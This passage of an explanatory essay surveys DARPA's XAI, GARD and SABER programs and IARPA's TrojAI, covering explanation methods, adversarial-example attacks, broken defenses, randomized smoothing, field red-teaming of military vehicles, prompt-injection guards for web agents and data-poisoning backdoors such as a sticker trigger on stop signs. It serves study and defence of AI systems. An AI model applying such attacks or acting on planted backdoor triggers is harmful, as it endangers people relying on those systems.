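DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website for the program's software toolkit. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, followed in August 2016. By then deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was the most accurate method for recognizing images, but nobody could work out the reason for a network's decision from the millions of numbers inside it.

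According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the agency wanted an explainable system to give its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. David Gunning managed the program, and David Aha led its evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory. The explanations were intended for people who rely on the system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue, or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. DARPA wanted these people to trust the system "appropriately", which means believing it when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

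Eleven teams built explainable systems. Five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on how to test their work.

DARPA reported spending $11.1 million on the program in fiscal 2017. Its March 2019 budget book, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. Those four years total about $73 million, and work continued into fiscal 2021. The true total could be lower because the 2020 figure is only a request; for 2019, DARPA requested $22 million and received about $3 million less.

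The awards varied a lot in size. Charles River Analytics, a company near Boston, led a team of two companies and two universities with a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) reports $808,450 over four years for work on the psychology of explanation. The Charles River team's funding, about $2 million a year, isn't much more than the $1.5 million cap on a one-year AI Forge project. They differ more in duration, since the Charles River team could count on four years of funding if it performed well.

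### Three routes to an explanation

DARPA organized the research around three strategies. The first, which it called "deep explanation", was to change a neural network, or add to it, so that it produced explanations. A team led by Raytheon BBN, for example, matched individual neurons in an image network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If the neurons for wheels and handlebars were both active, the system could generate the explanation that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

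Another strategy was to build models that people can read directly. The simplest example is a small decision tree, whose branches anyone can follow from the question to the answer. The University of Texas at Dallas led work on more powerful related models that combine logic with probabilities, and used them to recognize activities in cooking videos.

The remaining strategy, "model induction", is to experiment on the existing model as a black box until a simpler model can approximate its behavior. Charles River's system added and removed concepts that a user might recognize, measured how the network's output changed, and built a causal model from the results. Texas A&M trained simple models to mimic complicated ones.

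DARPA chose this mix because it saw a tradeoff between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha illustrate the tradeoff with a chart they call "notional", so its curve is assumed, not measured. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed the tradeoff in a widely read 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argued that on well-organized data, such as criminal records or loan applications, readable models are often just as accurate as complex ones, and also objected to model induction on principle. If a simple model agrees with the black box on 90% of loan applications, its explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the loan officer can't tell which ones.

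I think Rudin was right about tabular data, but this helped DARPA less because it cared a great deal about images and video. Interpretable models have never matched neural networks on those, so researchers still had to work out how to explain the networks.

### RISE, worked through

One of the program's best-known methods, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE), treats the model as a black box. It hides random parts of an image, records how the model's score changes, and averages the results (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The three researchers were at Boston University, a partner on a team led by the University of California, Berkeley.

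Suppose a model scores a photograph 0.90 for "cow". The photograph has three parts: an animal, grass and sky. Flipping a coin for each part to decide whether it stays visible gives eight equally likely versions. Suppose the model scores these versions as follows.

| Visible parts | "Cow" score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Animal | 0.30 |
| Grass | 0.20 |
| Sky | 0.00 |
| Animal and grass | 0.90 |
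| Animal and sky | 0.30 |
| Grass and sky | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The importance of a part is the average score of the versions that show it. For the animal, this is (0.30 + 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.55 for the grass and 0.35 for the sky. Only the differences between these values are informative. The sky's 0.35 equals the average of all eight scores, so showing the sky does not change the average score.

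A user learns from these numbers that the model relies on the grass almost as much as on the animal, and might guess that it will miss a cow on a beach. The numbers don't show that the two parts work together. The animal alone scores only 0.30, and adding the grass triples that score, but an importance map shows just two bright regions, not how they interact.

For a real photograph, the importance *S* of a pixel λ is

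S(λ) ≈ [ f(I ⊙ M₁) × M₁(λ) + … + f(I ⊙ M_N) × M_N(λ) ] / (N × E[M])

*I* is the image, and each *M* is a mask that sets each pixel's visibility from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask, *f* is the model's score, *N* is the number of masks, and E[M] is a pixel's average visibility. In the cow example, the sum for the animal is 2.40 and the divisor is 8 × 0.5 = 4, which again gives 0.60. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if the masks fully show or fully hide each pixel, the formula reduces to the average score when a pixel is included.

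Petsiuk and colleagues switch each cell of a 7-by-7 grid on or off at random with equal probability, enlarge the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount. They use a grid instead of individual pixels because scattered pixel changes can alter a model's score sharply without good reason. The grid alone has 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, about 560 trillion, so they sample 4,000 or 8,000 of them, depending on the network. Sampling this many makes the method slow, and the resulting map is sometimes still noisy.

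The maps can still be informative. When a popular network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, RISE traced the cow score to the one black sheep. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

To compare RISE with other methods, they deleted pixels from each image, starting with those the map rated most important, and tracked the model's score. With a good map, the score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. On a standard network, the area averaged 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, an earlier black-box method, and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals. RISE also scored best in a reverse test that restores pixels to a blurred image.

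These tests somewhat favor RISE, because both it and the tests work by hiding parts of an image. A half-hidden photograph is also unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that a model might therefore mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon.

### Testing explanations on people

DARPA did not accept such automatic scores as proof that an explanation works. Gunning and Aha write that researchers have to judge an explanation by how much it helps people, which takes psychological experiments. The Naval Research Laboratory drew up a common framework with four conditions. One group used the new system with its explanations, and another used it without them. A third group got partial explanations, such as which features mattered, and a control group used a conventional system that gave no explanations.

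The teams asked users how satisfied they were and tested whether users could predict what the system would do in new situations, performed the task better, and knew when to rely on the system. In the first round, in fall 2018, each team chose its own test problem, which probably made the results look better. DARPA planned to use government-chosen problems in later rounds.

Rutgers University's system explained a model by showing people a few well-chosen training examples. In an early report, Gunning and Aha wrote that this helped people reason more accurately about the model on unfamiliar images and judge when to trust it on familiar ones.

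In the Oregon State University study *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Andrew Anderson, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues had 124 people watch an AI play a simple strategy game. Some saw maps of which parts of the game most influenced the AI's choices, some saw bars showing each move's expected rewards, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the AI significantly better than those who saw neither. But they found the task much more mentally demanding, and in some situations predicted the AI's next move worse than everyone else.

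The Oregon State team later had more success by changing how people used the explanations. It adapted the after-action review, which soldiers use to go over an exercise step by step. People who followed this routine found more of the AI's reasoning flaws, with fewer false alarms, than people given only the explanations. This suggests that a good explanation may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

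The program managers summarized the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021), by Gunning, Eric Vorm, Jennifer Yunyan Wang and Matt Turek. By their count, about 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video, and the rest did the experiments on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but this is the weakest of the findings because people can like an explanation that misleads them. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and explanations that took too much effort to understand could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong than when it was right, and especially in unusual cases. That is probably the program's most important result for safety, since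 human checks matter most in those cases.

Berkeley's researchers also found that people trusted a system considerably more if they could give it advice as well as receive explanations from it. The extra trust is desirable only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

I would be cautious about applying these averages to military work. An online worker answering questions about photographs has much less training and much less at stake than an analyst looking for missile launchers. The managers also wrote the retrospective about their own program, although they reported its failures along with its successes.

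Measuring whether people understand an AI is also hard. Researchers often ask participants to predict the AI's next move and mark each prediction right or wrong. But if the AI rates two moves at 0.81 and 0.80, a participant who picks the second gets no credit despite understanding the AI quite well. In a later study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that traditional scoring can mislead for reasons like this. They instead used a measure called "loss in value", which accounts for how bad a wrong prediction is.

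Even so, DARPA did far more of this testing than most of the field. An MIT Lincoln Laboratory review of 18,254 papers on explainable AI found that fewer than 1% included tests of their explanations on people. Half of the papers that claimed to offer human-interpretable methods included no such tests.

### Convincing maps that ignore the model

Several popular methods had a more basic problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested saliency methods, which highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that explains the network should change completely under this test.

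For some methods, the map hardly changed. Guided backpropagation, for instance, kept producing crisp outlines of the object in the photograph, much as a simple edge detector would. People found these maps convincing because they expect to see the outline of a bird when a model recognizes a bird, but the maps mostly reflected the picture and contained little information about the model. Other methods passed, including Grad-CAM and the simplest gradient-based method.

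RISE avoids this failure because it builds its maps entirely from the model's scores, so random scores produce a random map. But it has the same weakness as the highlighting tool in the missile-launcher example. It shows where the model's evidence is, but not what that evidence is.

Petsiuk and colleagues criticized the usual test of saliency maps, which checks whether the brightest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. If a model recognizes cars partly by the road beneath them, an accurate map will highlight the road and fail the test. They still reported results on this test, and RISE did well, but they warned that a good score may be unrelated to what the network's output actually depends on.

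Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of tasks had distorted the results of the randomization experiments. If the object is the only distinctive thing in an image, saliency maps for a trained and an untrained network may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. When they used simple tasks designed to avoid this problem, some of the failures seemed to result from the original tasks rather than from flaws in the saliency methods.

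Another defense is that a map can be useful in practice without being a complete explanation. The black sheep gave the researchers a specific suspicion, which they could check by collecting more photographs of black sheep. I find this persuasive for developers, who can run that kind of check, but less so for the users DARPA had in mind. An analyst with ten minutes to decide can't run a follow-up experiment, and may take a neat outline as proof that the model is reliable.

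### What lasted, and who paid for it

RISE is the clearest example of a lasting method that the program helped fund. XAI partially supported the work, according to the RISE paper, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey published seven years later, still includes RISE among the methods for explaining image models.

DARPA contributed to network dissection, another well-known method, later in its development. Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017) to find out what individual units in an image network respond to. They ran the network on images in which people had labeled every pixel with concepts such as "wheel" or "grass", and compared the regions where a unit was most active with the labeled regions.

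Suppose a unit is highly active over 1,000 pixels, people have labeled 800 pixels as wheel, and 300 pixels fall in both groups. The two regions together cover 1,500 pixels, so the overlap is 300 / 1,500, or 20%. The researchers called a unit a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 4%, a generous threshold. They also found that single units matched human concepts better than random mixtures of units did, so the network was partly organized around concepts that people recognize. Measuring overlap doesn't show that the network uses its wheel unit to recognize bicycles. Showing that would take an experiment, such as switching the unit off.

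The paper appeared in April 2017, a month before XAI began. A longer version from November, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), acknowledges an XAI contract, along with support from NSF, the Office of Naval Research and several companies. DARPA therefore helped extend a method that already existed.

Several of the most widely used explanation methods did not come from the program. LIME came out in 2016, and DARPA cited its approach as an example of the research it hoped to build on. Grad-CAM was also public before the program started, although Raytheon BBN's team used it. SHAP, which divides credit for a decision among a model's inputs, came from the University of Washington in 2017, outside the program.

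Use by the military is harder to trace. The program produced XAITK, a collection of open-source software and other material that includes a version of RISE. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, described the program a year after it ended, so the officials who test weapons at least knew about it. Neither XAITK nor the page is evidence that a military unit ever relied on the explanations.

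### From image models to language models

Current research on the internals of language models grew mainly out of a line of work separate from XAI, much of it in companies. Chris Olah and colleagues at Google published *Feature Visualization* in 2017, the year XAI began. They generated images that strongly activate particular units to show what those units detect. Olah continued this work at OpenAI, where *Zoom In* (2020) traced how units combine into small circuits, and then at Anthropic. These companies funded the research themselves and had the staff, computing power and access to large models that it later required.

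Language models also posed a problem that network dissection couldn't solve. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so no one label fits it. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to split the activity of a small language model into thousands of separate features, many of which had one recognizable meaning.

Later work on language models is linked to XAI mostly through people and ideas. David Bau, first author on *Network Dissection*, later worked with Kevin Meng and others on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They scrambled the words "Space Needle" in a prompt so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. RISE uses a similar principle but hides parts of the input instead of changing the model's internal activity.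 Bau later led an NSF-funded project that lets other researchers run such experiments on large open models.

I would therefore credit XAI with supporting a generation of university researchers and taking user testing seriously, but not with founding the study of language models' internals. DARPA could hardly have planned for that in 2016, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist yet. But when the program ended in 2021, GPT-3 had been public for a year, and the program's main test problems still involved photographs, videos, games and simulated vehicles.

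## DARPA's robustness programs: GARD and SABER

DARPA studies deliberate attacks on AI in programs other than Explainable AI, whose user studies involved no attempts to fool the AI. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which began around 2020, looked for ways to defend models that process images, sound and video. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA announced in 2025, is building a team to attack military vehicles in the field and find out how vulnerable they are.

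### Small changes and broken defenses

An image classifier receives a standard photograph as a list of about 150,000 numbers, one for each color in each pixel. An attacker who knows how the classifier works can change every number slightly, pushing the result toward the same wrong answer each time. A person can't see the changes, but together they can make the classifier confidently wrong. Attackers can also alter the object itself, as with the taped stop sign. When DARPA announced GARD in February 2019, it cited a similar case in which a self-driving car's model mistook a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

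By 2019, researchers had proposed dozens of defenses, and other researchers kept getting around them. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes an arms race that the defenders were losing and a field that "now appears increasingly pessimistic".

A defense that stops known attacks may still fail against one designed specifically for it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents this for thirteen published defenses. The researchers read each paper for possible weak points, studied the source code and built an attack to match. They got past all thirteen, even though the defenses' creators had run their own robustness tests. The researchers reported results for every defense they had initially selected, so selective reporting doesn't explain the outcome. They concluded that nobody should trust a defense without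 a strong test of this kind, but not that the ideas behind the defenses were worthless.

Many researchers didn't take the advice. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack, developed with a language model's help, on a defense accepted at a top security venue. The attack cut the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. The paper calls the defense "obviously insecure" and notes that hundreds of new defenses appear every year.

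### How DARPA organized GARD

DARPA planned GARD as a four-year program in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. Theory teams were to explain why models are vulnerable and work out mathematical limits on what attacks and defenses can achieve. Defense teams were to build protection against whole classes of attack, including digital changes, physical objects such as stickers, and poisoned training data. Their defenses had to handle still images plus either sound or video. A testing team built a common testbed. No organization could hold awards for both defense and testing, so that none would evaluate its own defenses.

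Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams under a four-year, multimillion-dollar award (Intel, 2020). Bruce Draper, who later managed the program, counted about 15 partners in an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. Universities did most of the work on defenses, and companies did most of the testing. Draper thought Silicon Valley had neglected the subject because few of its AI products were safety-critical. Sabotaging a film recommendation does far less harm than sabotaging brakes.

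GARD's teams could not develop new attacks, and DARPA said the program would "rely exclusively on published attacks". The testers could add attacks as other researchers published them and adapt them to a test scenario. The restriction weakened the test because earlier defenses had failed against attacks designed specifically for them, and a new defense has no such published attack. DARPA may have wanted to avoid funding new attacks on AI in a program that published everything openly.

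### Certified robustness by randomized smoothing

Defenders could escape the arms race by proving that no attack below a certain size can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. DARPA asked GARD's theorists for defenses with performance bounds, and the best-known method of getting such a bound is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large an attack the method can rule out. The paper came out in the same month as DARPA's call, so it did not result from GARD.

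The method works with any classifier. A computer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most common label. An attacker then has to change which label is most common. This is hard because the noise is far larger than the attacker's change. Noisy copies of the altered image look much like noisy copies of the original, so the label counts can't differ by much.

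The guaranteed radius *R* is

R = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p_A* is the winning label's share of the votes and *p_B* is the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. *R* is a distance, and the size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image.

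Suppose a photograph of a truck has color values from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90% of its noisy copies (σ = 0.5) "truck" and 10% "bus". The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, so no change to the photograph smaller than 0.64 can stop "truck" from being the most common label.

The formula assumes the worst possible classifier. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the winner's position on the bell curve can fall by at most *d*/σ, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. In that worst case, a move of 0.32 lowers "truck" from 1.28 to 0.64, a 74% share, and raises "bus" to 26%. A move of 0.64 brings both positions to zero, and the vote is tied at 50%.

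A more decisive vote gives a larger radius, such as 1.16 for a vote of 99% to 1%. More noise also increases the radius, but only while the classifier can still recognize the truck. If doubling σ to 1.0 reduced the vote to 70% against 30%, the radius would shrink to 0.52. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several studies that found such an inherent tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

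On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% against changes smaller than 0.5. This means their classifier labeled about half the test images correctly and provably would have kept doing so under any attack of that size. This was an advance, since no other certified method had worked on ImageNet at all, but a classifier that is reliable on only half its images is not safe enough to use in a vehicle.

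The guarantee also covers very little of what an attacker might do. A radius of 0.64 doesn't cover a single pixel turning from black to white, which is a change of 1.73 (the square root of three, for three colors). If the change is spread evenly over the photograph, each pixel can shift by less than half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A sticker on a road sign is far outside this range, so the proof doesn't apply to it, though the classifier might still get the sign right.

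Smoothing is also slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still ranks it as the strongest certification method, but identifies the time it takes as its main weakness. Estimating the vote shares reliably requires many noisy copies of each image, and a moving vehicle has to interpret a new camera frame many times a second.

### GARD's targets and results

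GARD's main scores measure how much accuracy a defense recovers. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of ordinary images and an attack reduces this to 10%. An existing defense brings it back to 34%, and a new one to 70%. The new defense has recovered 60 of the 80 lost points, so its "defense figure of merit" is 60 / 80 = 0.75. The existing defense recovered 24 points, so the new one's "improvement over baseline" is 60 / 24 = 2.5. DARPA set these targets, with the figure of merit first:

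| Type of input | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The defense in the example passes Phase 2 for images. To pass Phase 3, it would have to be right more than 86% of the time under attack, almost as often as when there is no attack. The final target for sound and video is to beat the baseline a hundredfold. A defense can't normally recover more accuracy than the attack took away, so it can meet this target only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the loss. DARPA must have expected existing defenses to be nearly useless for sound and video.

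If the evaluators use a weak attack, a defense can score a perfect 1.0 and still fail against an attack designed for it. This makes the ban on new attacks more serious, because a high score would not have shown whether a defense was safe.

DARPA's *GARD* lists tools, data and training material, but DARPA's public pages on the program don't report how the teams did against the targets. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the program, said it had "built state-of-the-art defenses", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). That could well be true, but the state of the art was poor. Draper told Open Source Initiative that no single defense would be perfect forever, and expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other.

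### Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and their users

GARD's best-documented products are its free testing tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library that developers can use to test a model against standard attacks and add current defenses to it. IBM is one of its main developers. DARPA (2021) says that ART began outside GARD, which paid to extend it. Armory, which draws heavily on ART, is for people who test systems that others have built. It runs a defense through a set of attacks and scenarios in a repeatable way, so that laboratories can compare results.

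The program also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical stickers that confuse object detectors, and a collection of "test dummies" from Google, which are defenses that Google's researchers know to be broken. Researchers can practice evaluating defenses by finding out why each dummy fails. This trains them to attack their own ideas before publishing them, which addresses the weakness that the thirteen broken defenses had exposed.

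It's hard to tell who uses the tools now. Turek said in 2024 that DARPA had given some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for the rest of the department. He didn't name any weapon or vehicle that anyone had tested with them. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the program was ending. The August 2026 white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* cites GARD as evidence that adversarial testing is a recognized gap in defense, which suggests the program has had influence but doesn't show that anyone uses its tools.

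DARPA evidently didn't think the tools were enough for field testing. In March 2025 Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, presented the new program to potential bidders. His slides, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), list the gaps it should fill, including that "no adequate techniques and tools exist" for military teams to attack AI systems under operational conditions. The image credits on that slide include ART's documentation.

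### SABER and the whole vehicle

SABER deals almost entirely with attacks on military systems, which GARD's rules excluded. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. An enemy would have neither advantage. A printed pattern that fools a camera on a bench may fail outdoors because of glare, rain or the angle of view. But an enemy could also combine methods that academics study separately. DARPA therefore doesn't know whether these attacks are more or less dangerous in practice than the laboratory results suggest.

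In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that testers have focused too much on the model. An attacker might also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links, or the system that collects data and retrains the model. SABER covers physical methods, direct attacks on AI models, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, such as interference with a sensor.

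However, the attack has to work through the AI. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), includes, for example, breaking into a vehicle's computer and altering what its AI perceives so that the vehicle steers the wrong way. It excludes taking over the steering directly, because the same attack would work on a vehicle with no AI.

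Several companies develop the attack tools, and one integrator is to combine them into a single toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university-affiliated research centers, uses the toolkit in the field and works out the tactics. Other DARPA and government projects supply the vehicles and the "blue team" that operates them.

The attackers start without passwords, planted access or copies of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will vary how much the attackers know about the model, from full details to almost nothing. This is one of the better features of the design because it helps show how serious an attack is for the military. Protecting the model's details may be a sufficient defense against an attack that requires all of them,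 but not against one that requires almost no knowledge of the model.

### Two exercises and one score

SABER has a single 24-month phase with two nine-month exercises, each with four roughly week-long experiments. In the ground exercise, a self-driving vehicle has to cross rough terrain to reach a goal, and the attackers try to reduce its average speed. In the drone exercise, small rotary-wing aircraft fly reconnaissance or strike missions, and the attackers try to make the missions fail. In a question published in the FAQ, a bidder said the ground vehicle comes from RACER, DARPA's program on fast off-road driving, and DARPA didn't correct this in its answer. DARPA says RACER has since finished its own testing at Fort Irwin in California.

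Each exercise begins with a baseline experiment that uses existing tools. DARPA then expects the attackers' score to rise by 10%, 20% and finally 40% above that baseline. The score, called AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE), is

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect how much each term matters in the exercise.

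Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 mph slows to 15 mph in the baseline experiment, so *P* is 0.75. Time and cost are both 0.6, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. The sum is 0.375 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.675, and ARTE is 1 / 0.675 = 1.48. A 40% improvement would raise ARTE to 2.07, which requires a sum of about 0.48.

The attackers could achieve the 40% increase either by slowing the vehicle to about 7 mph without changing the attack's time or cost, or by leaving it at 15 mph and cutting the time and cost by nearly two-thirds. Both results are useful to know, since an enemy also cares what an attack costs. But a commander who hears only that the score rose by 40% can't tell whether the attack slows the vehicle more or is just quicker and cheaper. DARPA would have to report the three parts separately for the score to be much help in deciding whether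 to use the vehicle.

The targets also measure how much the attackers improve, and improvement is easier from a low baseline. A 40% rise would support Bastian's hypothesis that a team with specialized tools does better than one without them. Neither reaching nor missing 40% would establish whether the vehicle is safe.

### Awards and results so far

DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025, but the first contracts began in February 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, records an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems. The contract reimburses BAE's costs because DARPA judged the research too uncertain for a fixed price. Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $4,699,075, and HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) records 51 bids in that competition. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company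 in New York State, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It is developing physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company, which specializes in autonomous systems.

The three awards total about $12.6 million. That excludes the government team and the vehicles, which are probably expensive. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) noted in March that more awards could follow.

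The Lockheed contract runs through January 2028, which fits DARPA's 24-month plan. Counted from February 2026, the schedule would be as follows.

| Program months | Approximate dates | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | February–May 2026 | Preparation |
| 5–13 | June 2026–February 2027 | Ground vehicle exercise |
| 14–22 | March–November 2027 | Drone exercise |
| 23–24 | December 2027–January 2028 | Final toolkit and lessons |

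If the program is on schedule, the attackers had finished three of the four ground experiments by early December 2026. No results were public by then, and detailed ones may never be. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. These restrictions are reasonable because a list of ways to stop an Army vehicle would be valuable to an enemy, but they also prevent outside researchers from checking the findings as they can with Armory.

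According to SABER's FAQ, the attackers will give the vehicle teams feedback, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the program's scope. DARPA expects to pass the methods to the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and an Army office that simulates threats. This division of labor makes sense if the people who buy vehicles act on the test results, but after GARD they can't assume that a good defense is available.

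### What carries over to language models and agents

SABER covers small models that interpret sensor data and excludes language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already testing generative AI but neglecting older kinds of machine learning on the battlefield. That was a reasonable way to divide the work in 2025, but by August 2026 the Army was looking for AI agents that would defend its networks automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) quotes an official who worried about "a bunch of agents roaming around" that enemies could attack.

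Randomized smoothing, in its original form, transfers badly to such agents because it depends on a sensible measure of distance, which text lacks. Adding the word "not" to an order is a tiny edit, but it reverses the meaning. An attacker who plants a paragraph of instructions on a web page is making a large change. As with the voting defense against poisoned data, long written answers also rarely produce a majority.

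Adversarial training, which DARPA used as a baseline for GARD, carries over better. Developers attack a model during training and teach it to get the attacked examples right. *WARD* (2026) applies a similar idea to a guard model that checks the pages a web agent visits for malicious instructions. An attacking program rewrites the instructions until some get past the guard. A filter removes text that no longer makes sense as an attack, and the guard trains on the remaining successful examples in its next round. *WARD* added this loop because a guard trained on a fixed set of attacks remained vulnerable to attackers who watch how it reacts and adapt.

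WARD also shares a limitation of adversarially trained image models, which resist the kind of change they trained on but often fail against others. Its guard learns from one attacking program, so a human attacker with a different approach may still get past it. Independent researchers would need to try to break it, as they did with the thirteen image defenses in 2020.

GARD and SABER are probably most useful as examples of how to test. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends testing agents against attackers who adapt, and writing down in advance what the attackers know, which tools they can use and what counts as success. SABER's exercises set out much the same things for vehicles. Agent researchers may not have learned this from DARPA, since computer security used similar practices long before. But two fields with very different models have faced the same problem, which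 is some evidence that the lesson is general.

Bastian's complaint about testing only the model also applies to agents. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that people who test generative AI concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook the systems around them. For an email assistant, the surrounding system would include its permissions, its memory and the websites it reads. A model that resists 99% of malicious instructions can still be dangerous if the assistant it runs has access to the payroll.

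SABER's practice of hiring different kinds of attackers for one team could also be useful in exercises against frontier AI companies. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the government fund such exercises, and points out that cybersecurity teams usually know little about attacking models, while machine-learning specialists may lack the skills of a hostile state's hackers. SABER is an early attempt to put both in the same field exercise, and whether they work well together will matter for testing AI systems other than vehicles.

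The comparison does not hold for poisoned training data. SABER can test this kind of attack because a vehicle's perception model is small enough to retrain during an exercise. A frontier model's main training run is far too long and expensive to repeat for a test, and *AI Integrity* is uncertain about how to simulate an attack on it. Testers may instead have to examine the finished model for signs of tampering, the problem IARPA took up in its TrojAI program.

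## IARPA's TrojAI program to detect hidden backdoors

Research teams in TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) had to estimate how likely each model they received was to contain a backdoor. IARPA presented the program to potential bidders in February 2019, the month DARPA announced GARD, and ran its central contest from 2020 to late 2024.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that many organizations buy a finished model or download a free one and never see its training data. Detectors therefore had to judge models without that data. IARPA's fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024) describes the program's purpose as catching backdoored systems before the intelligence agencies use them.

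Majurski, Juba and colleagues give an example in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to a model's training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes the usual tests, but anyone who puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign can make the model read it as a speed limit sign. The input attacks in DARPA's programs mostly exploit weaknesses a model already has, whereas this attacker chose the weakness in advance and created it through the training data.

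### How the contest worked

Four teams took part under contract, led by the chip company Arm, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, the defense contractor Peraton and the nonprofit laboratory SRI International. Several universities worked with them. NIST and three other laboratories built the tests.

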